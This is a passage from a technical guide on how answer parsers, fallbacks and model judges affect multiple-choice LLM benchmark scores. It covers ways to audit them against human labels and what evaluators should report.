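This arrangement is better than forcing a label from the start because the model can reason first, but it makes small differences between conditions harder to interpret. Steering raised the average length of SmolLM2-360M's responses from about 74 tokens to 294, and responses of such different lengths may well fail to match at different rates. On ARC's harder science questions, steering raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 53.7% to 55.0%. To judge whether that gain came from better reasoning, a reader would want to know the share of answers that came from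 constrained decoding with and without steering.

Scores near chance are as ambiguous with a second model call as they are with a random fallback. SmolLM2-360M scored 50.4% without steering on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. Forcing the second call to choose a label for undecided responses could also produce that score.

The forced choice may also reflect a preference for one letter rather than the content of the question. When Hasan and Lwowski applied likelihood scoring to OmniMedVQA, Llama chose "A" on 459 of the 600 questions, but "A" was correct on only about 174. At least 285 of its answers were therefore wrong, so it could have scored no more than about 53% even if it had answered every other question correctly, which is less than it scored with the benchmark's crude nearest-option match.

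This result concerns probabilities taken before any reasoning, so it doesn't rule out forcing a label afterwards. Jo and colleagues' regeneration also compares letter probabilities, but it does so after the reasoning, which seems to guide the choice. A habitual preference for one letter is most likely to affect the choice when a response rambles or stops early, because the response then gives the model little reason to prefer any option. A random fallback would spread its guesses evenly over the options. A model with Llama's preference for "A" would gain most on a benchmark where "A" is often correct, and could score below chance on one where it rarely is.

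An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding a "no answer" label to the permitted outputs. The format remains easy to read, and the model is no longer forced to pick an option. The evaluator can check whether the model uses the label sensibly by comparing its outputs with human labels.

### Judges that see the answer key

A judge decides whether the response agrees with the answer key without first extracting a letter, so it can accept "the spleen" for option B. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge, BERT-as-a-Judge, with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and outputs a probability that the response is correct. The program marks the response correct if that probability is above 0.5.

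They trained it on about a million responses that Nemotron-Super-v1.5 had labeled right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of the time each method agreed with Nemotron's labels on three benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models were not trained specifically for judging.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with exact match | 88.1 | 88.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.2 | 56.9 | 65.9 |
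| JudgeLM-33B | 66.6 | 68.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.6 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 98.5 | 96.4 | 93.5 |

The trained judge nearly matches Qwen3-14B, which is almost 70 times larger, and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. Human annotators agreed with only 97.5% of the labels, so a one-point difference between two good judges means little. A judge trained on Nemotron's labels has also probably learned some of Nemotron's mistakes.

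The judge seems to compare texts rather than solve the problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version without the question, its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 97.7% to 97.3%. This is reassuring, because a judge that solved the problem might credit a response for being close to its own solution. But seeing the key could still bias any judge toward the correct option. If the key is B and the response says "It could be B or C", a lenient judge might mark it correct, while an extractor that can't see the key has no basis for favoring B.

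The format of the training responses also affects a judge's score. A judge trained on responses that ended with "Final answer:" scored 94.0% on free-form responses. A judge trained on free-form responses scored 97.6% on those and 97.4% on the formatted ones, so free-form training data is the better choice.

An untested judge can be much worse than a parser. Qwen3-0.6B and JudgeLM-33B both did worse than the patterns on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. JudgeLM-33B had correctly marked 81.3% of the letter-option questions in Yu and colleagues' test, so its accuracy there was a poor guide to its accuracy on these benchmarks.

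Jo and colleagues found even larger differences on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. They had several models grade the same responses from Qwen3-32B. The responses scored 3.1% when Qwen3-32B itself was the grader, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B, 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B, and 0% with xVerify, a model trained to check answers. In a sample of 100 responses, Qwen3-32B as grader marked 43 correct answers wrong. A capable model seems unlikely to be this bad at comparing short answers when the smaller Qwen3-14B gives plausible scores. The program may have failed to read the grader's verdicts, which are generated text and need their own parser.

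Like exact match, a judge that returns only right or wrong does not distinguish a wrong option from a missing answer. An evaluator can avoid this by allowing the judge a third verdict, "no answer", or by running an extractor first and using the judge to check its output.

A judge may be more accurate on some models' responses than on others, which its average accuracy doesn't show. On multiple-choice questions, BERT-as-a-Judge agreed with Nemotron's labels on 98.6% of responses from EuroLLM 9B but only 93.4% of those from EuroLLM 1.7B. Error rates of 1.4% and 6.6% could noticeably change the gap between the two models' scores, particularly if most of the errors shift scores in the same direction.

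## Checking a parser and reporting its effect

Evaluators can find out whether a parser or judge misreads some models more often than others only by comparing its output with human readings of the same responses. This takes less work than one might expect from a benchmark's size. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that their procedure takes roughly one person-day per benchmark.

### Labeling a sample of responses

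The check has six steps:

1. Store every raw response, with the option the program recorded, the pattern that found it and whether the response hit the token limit.
2. Draw a sample that includes both parse failures and successes.
3. Remove the answer key and the program's marks from the readers' copies.
4. Have a reader label each response with the option the model gave, "none" or "multiple".
5. Have a second reader label some of the same responses, and measure how often the two agree.
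6. Put the answer key back and count over-credit and under-credit.

Only 20 of the 130 MMAD responses in Hasan and Lwowski's labeled sample were clean answers. That mix suits a study of fallbacks, but checking the parser requires more clean answers. If readers find no mistakes in 20 of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 clean answers with no mistakes.

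A small sample will still catch a serious fault. The MMAD scripts that keep the first matching letter misread 15.9% of one reasoning model's answers, so a sample of 20 successfully parsed answers would have included about three of these errors. In a cascade, it makes sense to sample more heavily from the loosest patterns, which are the most likely to match a stray letter.

Hiding the answer key from readers prevents it from biasing them toward the correct option, as it might bias a judge that sees the key. In the audit, an option counted as given if the response stated its letter or its text.

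The evaluator later has to rejoin the labels to the answer key, and a file shifted by one row would make a good parser appear very inaccurate. To catch this error, Hasan and Lwowski's program compares the sequence of answer keys in the two files and stops if they differ.

### Measuring agreement

Two readers can agree often by accident. If each gives "none" to 90% of the responses at random and one other label to the rest, they will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

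κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, two readers who agreed on 90% of the responses would have a kappa of only 0.44.

The audit's two human readers had a kappa of 0.91 on the 40 MMAD responses they both labeled. One more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.87, so the second decimal place means little. Kappa between the model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and the human label was 0.956 on all 130 responses. The difference between the two kappas reflects only a few responses, so it isn't evidence that the model reads better than a person.

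On the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, the kappa between judge and human was lower, at 0.84 on 60 responses. It rises to 0.95 if "none" and "multiple" count as the same label, and this higher figure is the relevant one for counting scoring errors.

Once a judge has passed this check, it can label all the parse failures, such as Pixtral's 489 on MMAD. The judge needs a new check for each benchmark, and preferably for each model family.

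MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a benchmark of measurements on medical images, describes an LLM judge that never receives the correct value and must quote the sentence in which it found the answer. A program then finds that quote in the original response and takes the numbers from there, so the judge can't introduce a number that the model never wrote. A multiple-choice scorer could require the quoted sentence to contain the option's letter or text.

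The MedVision judge also processes responses that the pattern has already parsed, so evaluators can compare their answers without extra work. If the two disagree, the pattern's answer is used, so its misreadings remain in the scores. According to the documentation, the judge's output varies between runs even with greedy decoding. Evaluators should therefore publish the judge's stored output instead of expecting others to reproduce it.

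### Counting over-credit and under-credit

Joining the labels to the answer key sorts each response into one of a few groups. In these invented examples, the correct answer is always B.

| Reader's label | Program's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | correct mark |
| none | B | over-credit |
| C | B | over-credit |
| B | null | under-credit |
| B | D | under-credit |
| C | D | correct mark, wrong extraction |
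| multiple | null | correct mark |

The wrong extraction in the sixth row doesn't change the score, but it is worth counting separately because the same fault could add or remove a point on a question with a different key.

If the sample contains more failures than the benchmark does, the evaluator has to weight the results:

over-credit in the full score = f × (rate among failures) + (1 − f) × (rate among successes)

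MMAD's nearest-option match over-credited 40 of 65 sampled Pixtral responses (62%). This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because 55 of the 65 sampled responses were parse failures, compared with 29% of Pixtral's responses overall. If all 40 over-credited responses were parse failures, as seems likely, the rate among failures is 73% (40 of 55). Assuming no errors among the responses that parsed, over-credit accounts for about 21 percentage points of Pixtral's score (73% of 29%). Under-credit can be estimated the same way.

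It's better to publish the rates at which a parser wrongly gives and wrongly denies credit than only the difference between them. A parser that marks 5% of responses correct when they are wrong, and another 5% wrong when they are correct, leaves the total score unchanged but misgrades one response in ten.

### Patterns and judges against human marks

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual European model, compares pattern matching and model judges with human marks. It uses 1,200 annotations, covering three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The prompt asked for a reply with "the answer is X". The judge's score averages three language models' verdicts, so some of its percentages aren't whole numbers. The table omits the fourth benchmark, GSM8K, because its answers are numbers rather than options.

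| Benchmark | Model | Patterns | Judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 84.0 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80.0 | 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 66.3 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 73.7 | 73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59 | 61.0 | 59 |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 42 | 49.3 | 50 |
| GPQA | Qwen-3-32B | 54 | 64.0 | 62 |
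| GPQA | Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46.3 | 46 |

The patterns scored Gemma without error on all three benchmarks, apparently because it kept to the requested format, but they scored the other two models too low. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma tied at 59 under the patterns, while the human marks put Qwen 14 points ahead. On MMLU, Gemma was one point ahead of Qwen under the patterns and five points behind under the human marks. A five-point gap on only 100 questions is too small to show which model is better, but the scoring method clearly changed the comparison.

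The report measures agreement with Pearson correlations instead of kappa, and readers can work out the direction of the errors from each correlation and the two counts of correct responses. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the patterns marked 59 of 100 responses correct, the human marked 73 correct, and the correlation was 0.73. These figures are possible only if the human marked correct all 59 responses that the patterns did, plus 14 more. Across all nine rows, which cover 900 responses, the same calculation gives no responses that only the patterns marked correct and 51 that only the human did.

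The judges' correlations with the human marks were all above 0.96, but the judges still scored Qwen two points too high on GPQA and one point too low on MMLU. These correlations can't be compared directly with the audit's kappas. For the patterns on Qwen's MMLU-Pro responses, kappa would be about 0.69, although the marks agreed on 86 of 100 responses.

*EuroLLM-22B* uses judges for its main results, which seems right given these figures. But its check is weaker than the audit's in two ways. The annotator saw the correct answer, which may have encouraged generous readings, and marked only whether the response matched it, so the labels can't be used to count responses that gave no answer. The judges also return only true or false, so readers can't calculate a parse-failure rate for the main results.

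### Rescoring under more than one parser

Evaluators without time to label responses by hand can rescore the stored responses with a different parser. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* does this for six models on 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, averaging three runs. The prompt asked models to finish with "Answer:" and a label. A strict parser accepted only that format, while a robust parser allowed small variations in the answer marker. A third, "stored" parser used the label saved when the responses were generated. Its results were identical to the strict parser's, so the comparison effectively covers two rules.

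| Model | Robust parser | Strict parser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 47.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini leads GPT-5-nano by 1.2 points under the robust parser and trails it by 23.2 under the strict one. The study has no human labels to check the parsers against, but the robust one is much more believable in this case. Stray letters would match the answer key only about one time in ten on these questions, so they can't account for a gain of 24 points.

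Someone who had tested only the other four models would have concluded that the parser made no difference. A sensitivity check therefore has to cover every model in the results table.

The choice of parser also affected results that exclude parse failures. In another part of the experiment, the correct option was missing and the model was supposed to abstain. On questions that GPT-4.1-nano had earlier answered correctly in all three runs, it wrongly chose an option 45.5% of the time under the robust parser and 34.7% under the strict one. The two rates cover different sets of questions because the strict parser recognized fewer of the earlier correct answers.

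The study also shows why "failures count as wrong" can be an incomplete description. It counts finished but unreadable responses as wrong but excludes unfinished ones from its accuracy figures. For Qwen3-8B, 5.6% of responses were unfinished, and counting them as wrong would lower its accuracy from 91.4% to about 86.3%. Readers can make this correction for every model because the study publishes both rates.

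### What to publish

A published score should come with the parser, the fallback, each model's parse-failure rate, and the score under at least two rules. The description of the parser should include its patterns and their flags, the part of the response it searches, and its tie-break, which determines the match it keeps when it finds several. The failure rate alone is not enough, because the reasoning model on MMAD had a failure rate of zero and its score still changed by 9.5 points depending on the tie-break.

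The failure rate can change how a result should be interpreted. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to build counterexamples, then tested whether this made it better at choosing which of six conclusions follow from a set of premises. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, which looks like a loss of reasoning ability.

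But the share of responses with a final answer had also fallen, from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among those responses, accuracy fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. If accuracy had stayed at 37.7%, the score would still have dropped to 23.0%, so missing answers explain most of the decline. A better parser wouldn't have recovered many of them, because the trained model often reprinted the conclusions or repeated the same steps without choosing an answer.

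Hasan and Lwowski recommend scoring with two rules, a null value and the nearest-option match. The gap between the two scores shows how much the fallback matters, but the scores don't set limits on the model's true score. On PMC-VQA, Llama's nearest-option score was the lower of the two. For a new benchmark, a second parser or a model extractor that can return "no answer" would probably be more useful as the second rule, since it can recover real answers. Exclusion is a poor choice for the second rule because readers can already calculate its score from the null-value score and the failure rate.

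MedVision publishes both a strict report and a format-robust one, in which a judge reads the responses. On its tumor and lesion task, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's responses with a usable answer is 14.5% in the strict report and 97.9% in the format-robust one. The format-robust report also separates answers in the wrong format from responses with no answer, so a developer can see whether to fix the parser or the prompt.

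For the hypothetical models X and Y, which had failure rates of 5% and 30%, a full statement could be this short (the extractor's scores are invented):

> We used MMLU-Pro's first two patterns, ignoring case, to search the text after the reasoning. If there were several matches, we took the last one, and if there were none, we recorded a null value. Parsing failed on 5.0% of X's responses and 30.0% of Y's. With null values for these failures, accuracy was 60.0% for X and 56.0% for Y. When we used a model to extract answers from the failures instead, accuracy was 62.1% for X and 65.4% for Y.

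chigkim's community script for MMLU-Pro offers more than most published scores do, because it prints the number of random guesses and the number of lucky ones. Readers can use these counts to work out the null-value score. They can't take it from the script's adjusted score, which is an exclusion score because it drops the unreadable responses from the total.

### Reading a published score of 50%

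Suppose a paper reports 50% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions, and the parser failed on 20% of responses and picked an option at random for each. With a failure rate of f and k options per question, the random picks should have added about f/k = 0.20/4, or 5 percentage points. The remaining 45 points or so come from responses that parsed and were marked correct. Dividing 45% by the 80% of responses that parsed gives an accuracy of about 56% on those responses.

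The 45% is an estimate because the number of lucky guesses varies. With 200 guesses, it should be within about 1.2 points of the true figure 95% of the time. On a benchmark of 150 questions, the margin would be about 3 points. If the paper reports the number of lucky guesses, the reader can subtract that number instead of estimating it. If the questions have different numbers of options, as ekurtic pointed out for MMLU-Pro, the correction should use the average of 1/k over the failed questions.

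The model may have answered more than 45% of the questions correctly, since some of the unreadable responses may contain correct answers. If the parser read all the other responses correctly, the true share is between 45% and 65%. Labeling a sample of the unreadable responses by hand would narrow that range.

If the paper leaves out the failure rate, the same 50% could come from a model with no parse failures or from one with a rate of 67%. In the second case, the model would have answered every readable question correctly, for 33 points, and random picks would have added the other 17. The reader can't recover:

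- the null-value score, which could be anywhere from about 33% to 50%
- the accuracy on readable responses, which could be anywhere from 50% to 100%
- the share of a gap between two models that comes from random picks
- the amount by which the score would vary with a different random seed
- whether a low score reflects wrong answers or a fault in the prompt or parser
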